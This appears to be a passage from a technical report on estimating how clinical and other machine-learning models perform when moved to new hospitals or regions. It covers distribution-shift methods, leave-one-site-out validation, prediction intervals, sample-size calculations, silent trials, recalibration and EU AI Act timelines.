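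Software that detects changes in the input has a similar limitation. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three networks on one collection of aerial images and tested them on another. The networks lost 13.8, 10.3 and 7.4 points of accuracy on the same new images. Some detectors reliably flagged batches of unfamiliar images, but a developer can't tell from such an alarm whether the loss is 7 points or 14.

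### Reproducing the change on labelled data

Records can differ between regions because the people differ or because their data was recorded differently. For example, if the very low haemoglobin readings in Vietnam were unit errors, a developer who assumed those patients were severely anaemic would reweight the source data towards the wrong people.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how damaging this confusion can be. They used a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, customers listened less, which made them more likely to cancel. In another, a database fault recorded no listening at all for half the customers, though their behaviour had not changed. The team compared reweighting, which assumes that the customers themselves have changed, with their own version of optimal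 transport, which assumes that the records have changed and that each customer's outcome would have been the same.

| What happened | Forecast error, reweighting | Forecast error, optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault erased listening data | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the fault erased data, a developer who assumed that performance had not changed would have misjudged the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.09, a smaller error than reweighting gave.

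Leest and colleagues' own method reproduces each change on labelled source records. For example, if a fifth of the ages are missing in the new data, the developer deletes ages from the source records at the same rate and fills the gaps as the live system does. The developer then reweights the records using only variables the fault did not affect, runs the model and compares its answers with the known outcomes.

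The team tested this on the twelve public TableShift tasks, each with a natural difference between two populations and an artificial fault. When the fault was missing data, their accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting, 3.4 for assuming no change and 5.8 for optimal transport. Results were similar when the fault changed units or category names. However, assuming no change worked slightly better than their method for forecasting the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing data.

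The method also shows which differences are worth fixing. In one week of a simulated case, customer profiles failed to load for a large share of users, but fixing this would barely have improved the model's performance. A change in how the system recorded payment types reduced performance more. A developer preparing a model for a new hospital could test whether missing blood counts or different measurement units would reduce its performance more.

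Leest and colleagues mainly had in mind models already in use, whose owners can see which part of a data system has failed. Their main experiments assumed that the team had correctly identified every fault. When four faults occurred at once and the team knew of only some, the forecasts became less accurate. In week eight of the simulated case, the model's performance suddenly dropped sharply while the forecast stayed high. The cancellation rate had almost doubled since the week before for reasons nobody established, and nothing the team had reproduced could account for it.

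### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs from the target region | What has to be true | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Unlabelled inputs | Each kind of input keeps its error rate, and the source data include all kinds | A treatment or custom that nobody recorded changes the outcomes |
| Ulichney and Coston's estimator | Unlabelled inputs | The same, and recorded features explain whose outcomes are known | Doctors test patients for reasons they do not write down |
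| Accuracy on the line | Measured accuracy of a few other models | The new model follows the same line | Models with equal source accuracy differ widely, as on Camelyon17 |
| Agreement on the line | Unlabelled inputs, run through several models | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | The models share a shortcut |
| Confidence thresholds | Unlabelled inputs | A given confidence means the same chance of being right | The model is confidently wrong |
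| GeoSpOT | Coordinates, or unlabelled inputs | Accuracy falls as the distance grows | The ranking is weak, as on GeoDE |
| Leest and colleagues' method | Unlabelled inputs and details of how staff or software produced them | The developer knows about the changes that matter and can reproduce them | An unknown change lowers accuracy |

The best choice depends on what the developer expects to change. For a new scanner, confidence thresholds have the best track record, and developers can test them on other scanners whose images are already labelled. For a hospital with older patients but similar care, reweighting is more direct and its assumption is easier to discuss with doctors. For income or insurance records from another country, none of these methods is very reliable without local knowledge, because the records probably relate to the outcome differently there.

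Running several methods is most useful when their forecasts differ. Li and colleagues recommend human review or more labels if different confidence measures give very different forecasts, since this suggests a larger change than the method can handle. Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence, because methods that use only unlabelled inputs can all miss the same conditional shift. Adding more of these methods could not distinguish a type B error rate of 30% from one of 50%, but a random sample of 50 labelled type B cases from the target region would do so more than nine times in ten.

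## Forecasting from a model's record at earlier sites

A developer who has tested a model at several hospitals can use those results to forecast how it will do at the next one. The forecast requires no data from the target region, not even unlabelled records. But the developer needs results from enough hospitals, and a reason to think that the next one differs from them no more than they differ from each other.

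### Leaving out one site at a time

Developers often test a model on a random part of their data. If the data come from five hospitals, the training and test sets both contain patients from all five, so the test measures how well the model does on new patients at familiar hospitals. What the model has learned about each hospital's machines, patients and labelling habits still helps it on this test. In Zech and colleagues' pooled X-rays, recognising the hospital was enough to reach an AUC of 0.861.

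In leave-one-site-out validation, the developer trains the model on four of five hospitals and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital has been left out once. The developer then trains the final model on all five. Medical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends it over a single split by region, partly because it shows how much performance varies between places. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends more generally that developers split the data by whatever will be new when people use the model, such as the patient, device or hospital.

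Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared both kinds of forecast with a model's actual performance at a new source. They used 103,438 ECGs from five sources, three of them Chinese, one American and one mainly German. They held back each source in turn, used the other four to forecast a model's AUC in both ways, then trained the model on all four and tested it on the held-back source. In the table, a positive average error means that the forecasts were too high, and the typical error is the root mean square error.

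| Model | Average error, random split | Average error, leave-one-site-out | Typical error, random split | Typical error, leave-one-site-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual neural network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | below +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Random splits overestimated the performance of all four models, and leaving out whole sources removed most of that bias. This helped much less with forecasting the result at a particular source. The residual network's typical error was still 0.137, enough to separate a good model from a mediocre one. Five sources are too few to establish that the bias is gone, since the residual network's average error of −0.006 has a standard error of about 0.06. More than 70% of the recordings came from China, so the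 study provides little evidence about moving a model between countries.

Leave-one-site-out forecasts can also be too pessimistic, because each test uses a model trained on fewer hospitals than the final model. Leinonen and colleagues warn that this matters most with only two or three hospitals, where removing one removes much of the variety in the training data. Having more sites also gives a better estimate of the variation between them. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a study that used leave-one-site-out testing on heart-failure models with 225 English general practices.

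Performance sometimes drops only slightly at new sites. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* reports an AUC of 0.769 on the data used to build a model and 0.753 on held-out hospitals, but all four hospitals were in Dhaka.

How much a model's performance varies between sites can also depend on the measure. In *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction*, a model's AUC varied no more between held-out hospitals than chance would explain. But the gap between the average predicted risk and the actual frequency of complications did vary, mainly because of one hospital that had supplied few patients.

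### The average hospital and the next one

Random-effects meta-analysis turns a list of results into a forecast. It assumes that the model has a different true AUC at each hospital, and that each test measures that AUC with some sampling error. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* writes this as

$$Y_k \sim \text{Normal}(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2), \qquad \mu_k \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \tau^2)$$

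where $Y_k$ is the measured AUC at hospital *k*, $\mu_k$ is the true AUC there and $\sigma_k$ is the sampling error. The average over all hospitals is μ, and τ is the standard deviation of the true AUCs around it.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range for μ, the average. A hospital that is about to install the model needs a range for its own AUC, which is called a prediction interval:

$$\hat\mu \pm t \times \sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

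SE is the standard error of the estimated average, and *t* comes from Student's distribution, usually with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are hospitals.

Suppose a developer has tested a model at eight hospitals. The mean AUC is 0.78, its standard error is 0.015 and τ is 0.04. The confidence interval for the average is about 0.745 to 0.815. With six degrees of freedom, *t* is 2.447, so the prediction interval is 0.78 ± 2.447 × √(0.04² + 0.015²). This is about 0.675 to 0.885, three times as wide as the confidence interval. If the next hospital needs an AUC of at least 0.70, the same calculation gives about a 5.5% chance that the model will fall short.

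Testing at more hospitals would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval only to about 0.70 to 0.86, because the hospitals differ. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, show the same limit for predictions about individual patients. In one simulation, spreading 200 training patients over 40 centres instead of 5 cut the mean squared error at new centres from 5.90 to 5.21. No model trained only on other centres could get the error below 5, because the simulated patients varied so much within and between centres. Differences between centres accounted for 4 of that 5, and nobody can predict those differences without information about the new centre.

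Eight hospitals are also too few to measure τ well. An estimate of 0.04 is compatible with a true value from about 0.026 to 0.08. Using *t* accounts for this uncertainty only roughly.

The results for Epic's second sepsis model show how wide a prediction interval can be with only four sites. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. If we ignore sampling error, which is small in samples this large, the formula gives a prediction interval of 0.65 to 1.09, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. Statisticians therefore usually convert AUCs to log-odds before pooling them, then convert the interval back. That gives 0.48 to 0.98, which ranges from no better than guessing to nearly perfect. Even after conversion, the true AUCs may not follow a normal distribution, and *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* cautions that prediction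 intervals can be wrong if they do not.

### Intervals for models in use

Many reports give only the narrower interval. For Epic's first sepsis model, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The review also attributes 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, so the next hospital's AUC may not be close to 0.65. A reader who sees only the confidence interval could easily miss this.

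The published figures are enough for a rough prediction interval. The review pooled three studies, one with separate results for nine hospital systems, so it apparently combined 11 results. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.023. If nearly all of that comes from differences between sites, τ is about 0.023 × √11 = 0.076, and the prediction interval is about 0.47 to 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs from external tests that also range from 0.47 to 0.83. The exact match is luck, and the tests may overlap with those in the review, but the prediction interval clearly describes what hospitals found better than the confidence interval does.

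Prediction intervals can also help a hospital choose between models. ADNEX and the older Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI) both estimate whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* pooled their results in several ways and found that ADNEX had a higher average AUC and narrower prediction intervals. A later Danish study, *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI*, tested both models again.

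| Model | Average AUC in earlier tests | Denmark, specialist centre | Denmark, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX | 0.92–0.94 | 0.849 | 0.883 |
| RMI | 0.85–0.89 | 0.789 | 0.763 |

In Denmark, both models performed below their averages. ADNEX stayed ahead, as expected from its record, but a Danish hospital that relied on the average of 0.92 would have been too optimistic.

### When the next site is unlike the earlier ones

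Such a forecast assumes that the next site resembles a random draw from the same population as the earlier sites. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* says that its prediction intervals apply to future validation studies "comparable to the studies included". If the earlier sites were eight hospitals in one country, a ninth hospital there with similar patients and records may well be comparable. A first deployment abroad usually isn't, and the spread among the eight hospitals doesn't show how much countries differ.

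For example, Yang and colleagues' COVID-19 model had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.82 at four English hospital groups. The formula cannot give a prediction interval that reaches below 0.62 for these groups, whatever the two middle values were. Both Vietnamese results, 0.577 and 0.515, were lower. A developer could have known in advance that the Vietnamese patients were in another country and in intensive care, and should not have used the English interval for them.

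The remedy is to leave out whole countries instead of single hospitals, and to calculate the interval from each country's results. Few developers have enough countries to do this. With three countries there is one degree of freedom and *t* is 12.7, so the interval will cover nearly every possible AUC unless the three results are almost identical. Using twenty hospitals in each country would make each country's average more precise, but there would still be one degree of freedom.

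### Using visible differences to bound hidden ones

A prediction interval is the same for every new site. A developer with unlabelled data from the target region would also want to know whether a site whose patients look unusual is likely to have unusual outcomes. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) investigated this with 680 studies at 65 sites, which together tested 25 hypotheses. The data came from replication projects, in which many research groups repeat the same experiments. The paper examined how well treatment effects carry over from one site to another, not the accuracy of predictive models.

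Results still differed between sites after adjusting for participants' recorded characteristics. Intervals that allowed only for differences in those characteristics (covariate shift) missed the target site's result too often, so the relationship between characteristics and outcomes must also have differed (conditional shift). But the size of the covariate shift often gave an upper bound on the size of the conditional shift, so conditional shift tended to be small between sites whose participants had similar recorded characteristics.

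Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler say that the bound holds often but not always, and that the pattern appears only with their own standardised measures of the two shifts. The choice of sites also matters. According to Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, systematic differences between laboratories are unlikely in one of the projects, Pipeline, because it invited laboratories where theory predicted that the original finding would replicate. A company that takes a model to a new country does not have sites selected in this way.

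Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, offer a possible explanation. They call covariate shift a sparse change because it affects only part of the process that generates the data. They suggest that real populations often differ in a dense way, through many small random changes that make some combinations of characteristics and outcomes slightly more common and others slightly less common. If so, a single number δ describes the strength of the shift, and the average of any quantity, recorded or not, changes between sites by about δ times that quantity's standard deviation.

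A model's error is such a quantity, so the theory implies a forecast of accuracy. Suppose age, weight and other recorded characteristics typically differ between two hospitals by a tenth of a standard deviation, after allowing for sampling error, so that δ is 0.1. If the model is wrong on 10% of source patients, its errors (1 for wrong, 0 for right) have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The error rate at the new hospital should therefore differ by about 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 4% to 16%. The calculation requires no outcome data from the new hospital, but it fails if one large difference affects the outcome and not the recorded characteristics. English ability in Puerto Rico may have been such a difference.

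### Later tests closer to prediction

Jin and Rothenhäusler extended the method to cases where some characteristics differ systematically, as when a hospital specialises in older patients. They reweight for those characteristics and treat the remaining differences as random. In one test, they used census records from one American state to estimate the share of people in another who earned more than $50,000. Their intervals contained the right answer much more often than intervals based on covariate shift alone, but still not often enough for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee. This test is closer to the developer's problem than a psychology experiment, but it still forecasts an average outcome rather than a model's error rate.

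Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, tested the theory that differences between places look random in data used for prediction. Sales at ten stores fitted the theory well. Medicare payments to hospitals in California and the Midwest fitted it partly, with some differences larger than random changes would produce. Blood lead levels in a national survey clearly departed from it over gaps as long as 16 or 18 years. The theory therefore did best for stores within one dataset and worse for larger changes in place or time, which developers most need to forecast.

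They also used the theory to improve a network trained on Californian hospitals, adjusting it using only summaries from each of seven Midwestern states, such as average payments by type of treatment. This cut the mean squared error by 26% to 39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, but made almost no difference in Missouri and Indiana. The method needs more than unlabelled data because the summaries include average outcomes, but governments often publish averages when they cannot release individual records.

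*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) examined models that had lost accuracy and found that reweighting recovered at most 15% of the loss and sometimes made performance worse. The paper concludes that covariate and label shift alone cannot explain the losses. It also says its samples were probably too small for reweighting to work well, which weakens that conclusion.

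Its other result fits the random-shift theory less well. Changing how the model used less than a third of the features, and in some cases only one, recovered 90% of the lost performance. That looks more like a few specific relations changing than many small random changes. If accuracy is usually lost this way, a developer cannot assume that small differences in the recorded characteristics mean small differences in the hidden ones.

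## Testing in the target region before release

Developers cannot learn what is hidden in a particular region from results elsewhere, so someone eventually has to test the model on the region's own cases. Collecting outcomes is usually the expensive part, so it makes sense to begin with checks that don't require them and move on to the later stages only if the model passes the earlier ones.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can miss |
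|---|---|---|
| Written list of mechanisms expected to differ | Foreseeable differences in equipment, treatment and definitions of the outcome | Anything nobody thinks of |
| Checks on unlabelled local data | Wrong file formats or units, missing fields, unfamiliar patients, an absurd number of alerts | Different outcomes for the same inputs |
| Labelled sample of local records | Low sensitivity or specificity, poor calibration | Faults in the live data, failures in small groups |
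| Silent trial | Faults in the live data, late test results, recent changes in patients or care | How staff respond to the model |
| Limited release with stopping rules | Effects on staff and patients | Very rare failures, and missed cases that nobody looks for |

### A written list and a look at the inputs

The list covers the differences that S nodes mark in a selection diagram. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, suggest asking whether the data are defined or collected differently, whether the patients are different, and whether doctors treat them differently. An entry is most useful if it includes a prediction. If the local laboratory is slow to return blood counts, for example, a developer can plan to measure a sepsis model's performance in the first few hours separately.

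Knowing the training data also helps developers choose whom to include in a local test. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes a public imaging dataset in which 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which treats the condition. A model trained on these images may rely on the tubes and so raise false alarms for patients who have one for another reason. A developer who knew this could include such patients in the local sample, along with patients with an untreated collapsed lung.

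Kwong and colleagues' model predicts which children will need surgery on a kidney that is swollen because urine drains poorly, using ultrasound images of the kidney. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90, with 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity. Between August and December 2020, the team ran it on 523 kidney scans from 150 new patients without showing clinicians the results. The AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every scan.

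The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. The team therefore gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, but AUC rose only to 0.51. Then they noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Running the new images through the same processing steps did not help until the team also saved them as JPEGs. AUC then rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side, so the differences between the patients had little to do with the failure.

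This fault could be discovered without knowing the patients' diagnoses. Based on its original sensitivity and specificity, the model should have flagged about 38% of scans in the earlier test, so flagging all of them was an obvious warning. This happened at the developers' own hospital, and such mismatches have many more chances to occur at a hospital in another country.

### How many labelled cases a test needs

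Suppose a developer expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 139$$

where *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error. All 139 people must have the disease, because healthy people provide no information about how many ill ones the model catches. If 2% of patients are ill, the developer needs 139 / 0.02 = 6,950 patients. Even that many will contain fewer than 139 cases about half the time, and a 95% chance of finding enough takes about 8,000.

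The required sample size also depends on the sensitivity, which the developer doesn't know yet. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a heart screening test with 80% sensitivity. Estimating that to within 5 percentage points would take 246 cases, or 12,300 patients at 2% prevalence.

A developer with a narrower question can manage with fewer cases, while questions about subgroups require many more:

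| Aim | People with the disease | Patients at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 50% | 20 | 1,000 |
| Show that sensitivity is above 80%, if it is really 90% | 83 | 4,150 |
| Estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points | 139 | 6,950 |
| Do so in each of four equally large groups | 556 | 27,800 |
| Estimate the difference between two equally large groups to within 5 points | 554 | 27,700 |
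| Estimate sensitivity to within 5 points in a group that makes up 10% of patients | 139 in that group | 69,500 |

(The second row gives an 80% chance of success. It requires the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to be above 80%.)

Even a small sample would therefore reveal a collapse like the one in Toronto, but detecting a moderate drop in performance for a minority group may take more patients than a hospital sees in years.

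Repeated measurements of the same people can make a sample look larger than it is. Kwong and colleagues' first trial included 136 scans of blocked kidneys, close to the 139 that the formula requires, but they came from only 45 patients. The model is likely to make similar errors on several scans of the same kidney, so the scans provide less information than 136 independent cases would.

The team's second trial had the same problem with subgroups. Kwong and colleagues report sensitivity above 90% in every group, including 100% for girls, and take this as support for the model's safety. But only six of the scans with blocked kidneys were of girls. Detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%, even if the scans are independent.

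Few studies seem to plan for this. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye. Only 22% of the studies included a sample-size calculation, and seven of the products had no published peer-reviewed evidence.

### Targeted sampling and its cost

A developer can cut these numbers by choosing whom to sample. If the developer is concerned about a group that makes up 10% of patients, reviewing only that group's records reduces the number of patients from 69,500 to 6,950. The developer must then reweight the results to estimate performance for the whole hospital.

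A developer could instead start with patients already known to be ill, such as those in a disease register, and might then need only 139 of them and a similar number of healthy people. But a register contains only the cases that doctors found. Where specialists are scarce, it may leave out many mild or unusual cases, which would make the model's sensitivity look better than it is.

A third approach is to have experts check everyone the model flags and a random sample of the rest. Among 6,950 patients with 2% prevalence, a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags about 806, of whom 125 are ill. The other 6,144 include 14 missed cases. If experts check 1,000 of them, the total number of checks falls from 6,950 to about 1,800, but the developer is much less certain about missed cases, which are often the most dangerous errors. On average, the experts will find about two missed cases,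 each representing about six among the 6,144. The estimated sensitivity would be 100% if they found none and 80% if they found five.

Poorer regions need equally large samples but have fewer experts to check them. Thailand, for example, has few retinal specialists. If one needs two minutes per patient, checking 6,950 patients takes about 232 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work. Small hospitals also need as large a sample as big ones. A hospital with 2,000 eligible patients a year would need about three and a half years to reach 6,950, by which time its patients and equipment might have changed. Several similar hospitals could pool their cases, but the average could then hide a failure at one of them.

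### Silent trials

Stored records have usually been cleaned, and they include results that arrived after the moment of prediction. A silent trial instead tests the model on the data available at that moment. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using this phase to check calibration, subgroup performance, delays, missing data and how often the model receives data from patients it was not designed for.

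Dutta and colleagues' silent trial of the Epic sepsis model covered nearly 200,000 encounters, but most hospitals would have far fewer to work with. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where researchers ran a model on 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. When each child was admitted, the model predicted how long they would stay, and the researchers stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. They measured the model's performance each month, which can reveal a decline that a six-month average would hide.

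A silent trial needs reliable outcomes as well as live data. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against a clinical ground truth established on site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidelines, would like silent trials to become mandatory when hospitals adopt AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

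Some outcomes take too long to measure before release. Doctors may follow a child with a swollen kidney for several years, so a five-month trial may count as healthy a child who later needs surgery. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the later one. That correlation may differ between regions, for instance if surgeons in one country operate sooner.

A silent trial cannot show what staff would do with the model's output, because they do not see it. In the Thai eye clinics, such a trial could have shown how many photos were rejected, but not how patients felt about travelling to another clinic because of a rejected photo.

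### Limited release with stopping rules

The next stage is to let a few clinics or wards use the model. For AI agents in pathology laboratories, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot in which a person approves the agent's actions, the agent has limited permissions, and staff have already tested a way to work without it.

The developer and hospital should agree in advance on what result would make them pause the model. Suppose they expect a sensitivity of 90% and decide to pause if the model misses six or more of the first 20 confirmed cases. A model with 90% sensitivity has about a 1% chance of being paused by mistake. A model with 50% sensitivity has a 98% chance of being paused, but one with 70% has only a 58% chance. Repeating the check on each new batch of 20 cases gives more chances to catch the model with 70% sensitivity, but it also raises the chance of pausing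 the one with 90% to about 13% over 12 batches.

This rule works only if somebody looks for missed cases among the patients the model did not flag. Otherwise, the hospital will learn of missed cases slowly or never. Rules about rejected images, system failures or alerts per nurse are easier to apply, because staff can count these within days.

A limited release is too small to rule out rare failures. If a particular failure never occurs in 1,000 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. That rate may be far too high for a wrong dose that might kill a patient, so human approval may have to continue after the limited release.

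### Changing the threshold, recalibrating or retraining

When a model fails one of these tests, the developer should check the data for faults before changing the model. In Toronto, retraining on the mismatched files might have raised the AUC, but it would have used labelled scans to fix a problem that changing the file format could mostly solve.

If the model still ranks patients well, a new alert threshold may be enough. Kwong and colleagues had chosen a threshold to catch 90% of blocked kidneys. After they corrected the files, the model caught 98% but cleared only 32% of the others, so the threshold was too low for the new scans. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) similarly warns that hospitals cannot adopt each other's score thresholds without calibrating them on local cases. Its system uses these scores to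 decide which of an AI agent's answers a clinician must review.

Recalibration changes the stated risks themselves. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local outcomes:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the model's original risk and *p*′ the corrected one. Changing *a* raises or lowers everyone's risk, and changing *b* spreads the risks out or draws them together. Suppose that 20% of local patients with a stated risk of 10% are ill. Their odds of illness are 1:4 instead of 1:9, which is 2.25 times what the model predicted. If *b* is 1, the same factor applies to everyone's odds, and a stated risk of 30% becomes 49%.

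Estimating two numbers requires far fewer labelled cases than retraining a network. But recalibration leaves the patients in the same order as long as *b* is positive, so it cannot improve AUC. It also cannot correct errors that affect only one group, such as the neck-fracture model's false alarms for older people. These problems call for local retraining, a new input variable or, as *From bedside to bench* suggests, a separate version of the model for the population concerned.

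The changed model then needs a new test on patients whose data weren't used to change it. Suppose a developer has 20 local patients with the disease and sets the threshold so that the model catches exactly 18 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. On new patients, its sensitivity will average about 86% and could plausibly be from 68% to 97%. Retraining adjusts many numbers instead of one threshold, so testing a retrained model on the patients used to retrain it can be even more misleading.

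Kwong and colleagues added the scans from the first silent trial to the training data, then tested the new model on 711 later scans from 202 patients. AUC was 0.91, with 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity. The model ranked patients as well as it had in the original test, but the threshold still produced more false alarms.

Testing is harder after release because doctors act on the model's predictions. Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that prevents half of the complications. Only 15 patients then have one, so the model appears to have overstated the risk twofold. If the developer recalibrates it to 15%, doctors may stop treating such patients, and more of them will have complications. The developer therefore has to account for treatment, or compare these patients with similar ones whose doctors did not see the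 score.

### Whether local validation should replace external validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before use and repeat the test regularly, as software companies already do with their models. They think the medical field is wrong to rely on external validation, because researchers often choose external datasets for their availability, and a good result on one or two of them is weak evidence that the model will work at the next hospital. They suggest starting with historical records where these exist, then running a silent trial and fine-tuning the model on the data from the trial.

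They consider universal models especially unrealistic when the inputs reflect how a hospital operates. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also point out that a model's usefulness depends on what staff do with its output, which differs between hospitals. This second point is a stronger argument for testing during live use than for silent trials.

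Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) start from similar premises in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time, so no single study can show that a model works in general. But they reach a different conclusion, that researchers should develop fewer new models and do more and better validation studies of promising ones to learn how much performance varies, while monitoring and updating models in use.

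The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because the same study can be both an external and a local validation. Michigan's test of the first Epic sepsis model was external because the hospital had supplied no training data, and local because the hospital was using the model. The two sides still disagree about whether a hospital needs evidence from anywhere else.

A hospital choosing between five products cannot run five silent trials, but it can use published external tests to rule out products that failed at similar hospitals. These tests also let outsiders check a company's figures, but they are still uncommon. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) found that only nine of 59 publications on predicting lung complications around surgery had tested a model at an independent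 institution. Lee and colleagues nevertheless expect local development and adaptation to bring these models into use sooner than widespread deployment of a single model.

Results from elsewhere can also make a small local test more informative. Suppose a model has caught 90% of cases on average at comparable hospitals, with a standard deviation of 4 points between them. At a new hospital with only 30 cases, it catches 24, or 80%. That result alone has a margin of error of about 14 points. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives an estimate of 88%, with a margin of about 7 points. This estimate would be misleading if the new hospital were very different from the others, which is when local evidence matters most.

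An external test can also underestimate how well a model will perform where it is deployed. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) measured how much each patient at an outside hospital differed from the patients in the training data. Prediction errors increased with this difference, more steeply at some hospitals than at others. A poor average result at an outside hospital may therefore come mainly from unfamiliar kinds of patient, and the model might still be suitable for a hospital that rarely sees them.

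The strongest practical objection to relying on local validation is its burden on small hospitals. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on software that finds lung nodules on CT scans, says that community hospitals lack the funding, physics support and standardised scanning procedures of academic centres, and have few practical tools for checking a model after installation. A hospital with ten AI products would need ten local validation tests, repeated every year or after every major update. There is also little evidence about how well hospitals keep up this testing. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few studies that directly show how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

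The company could pay for external tests at varied hospitals, and each new hospital could run a short local test to detect large failures. Many hospitals would then have to pool data after release to detect smaller drops in performance and drops in particular patient groups.

### What the rules require as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule about regional data. Article 10(4), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires that training, validation and test data for high-risk systems take into account the characteristics of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. Other parts of the article require developers to state their assumptions about what the data represent and to identify gaps. This is close to the written list that begins the test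 sequence, but the article does not set a sample size or require a separate test at every hospital.

Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if it was trained and tested on data that reflect the intended setting. A model trained in California and then tested in Portugal would not clearly qualify for this presumption, because the article mentions both training and testing. The developer could still try to show compliance in another way.

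These duties are law but do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in employment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. This amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), just before the original deadline for the Annex III uses.

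Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. The amending regulation does not specify whether retraining a model for one hospital counts as a significant change.

Most AI medical devices will be high-risk under the EU AI Act because they need an outside body's approval under EU device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that manufacturers will have to follow both laws. The device rules already apply. The European Commission has proposed making them the main framework and giving the AI Act a smaller role, so manufacturers' duties could change again before August 2028.

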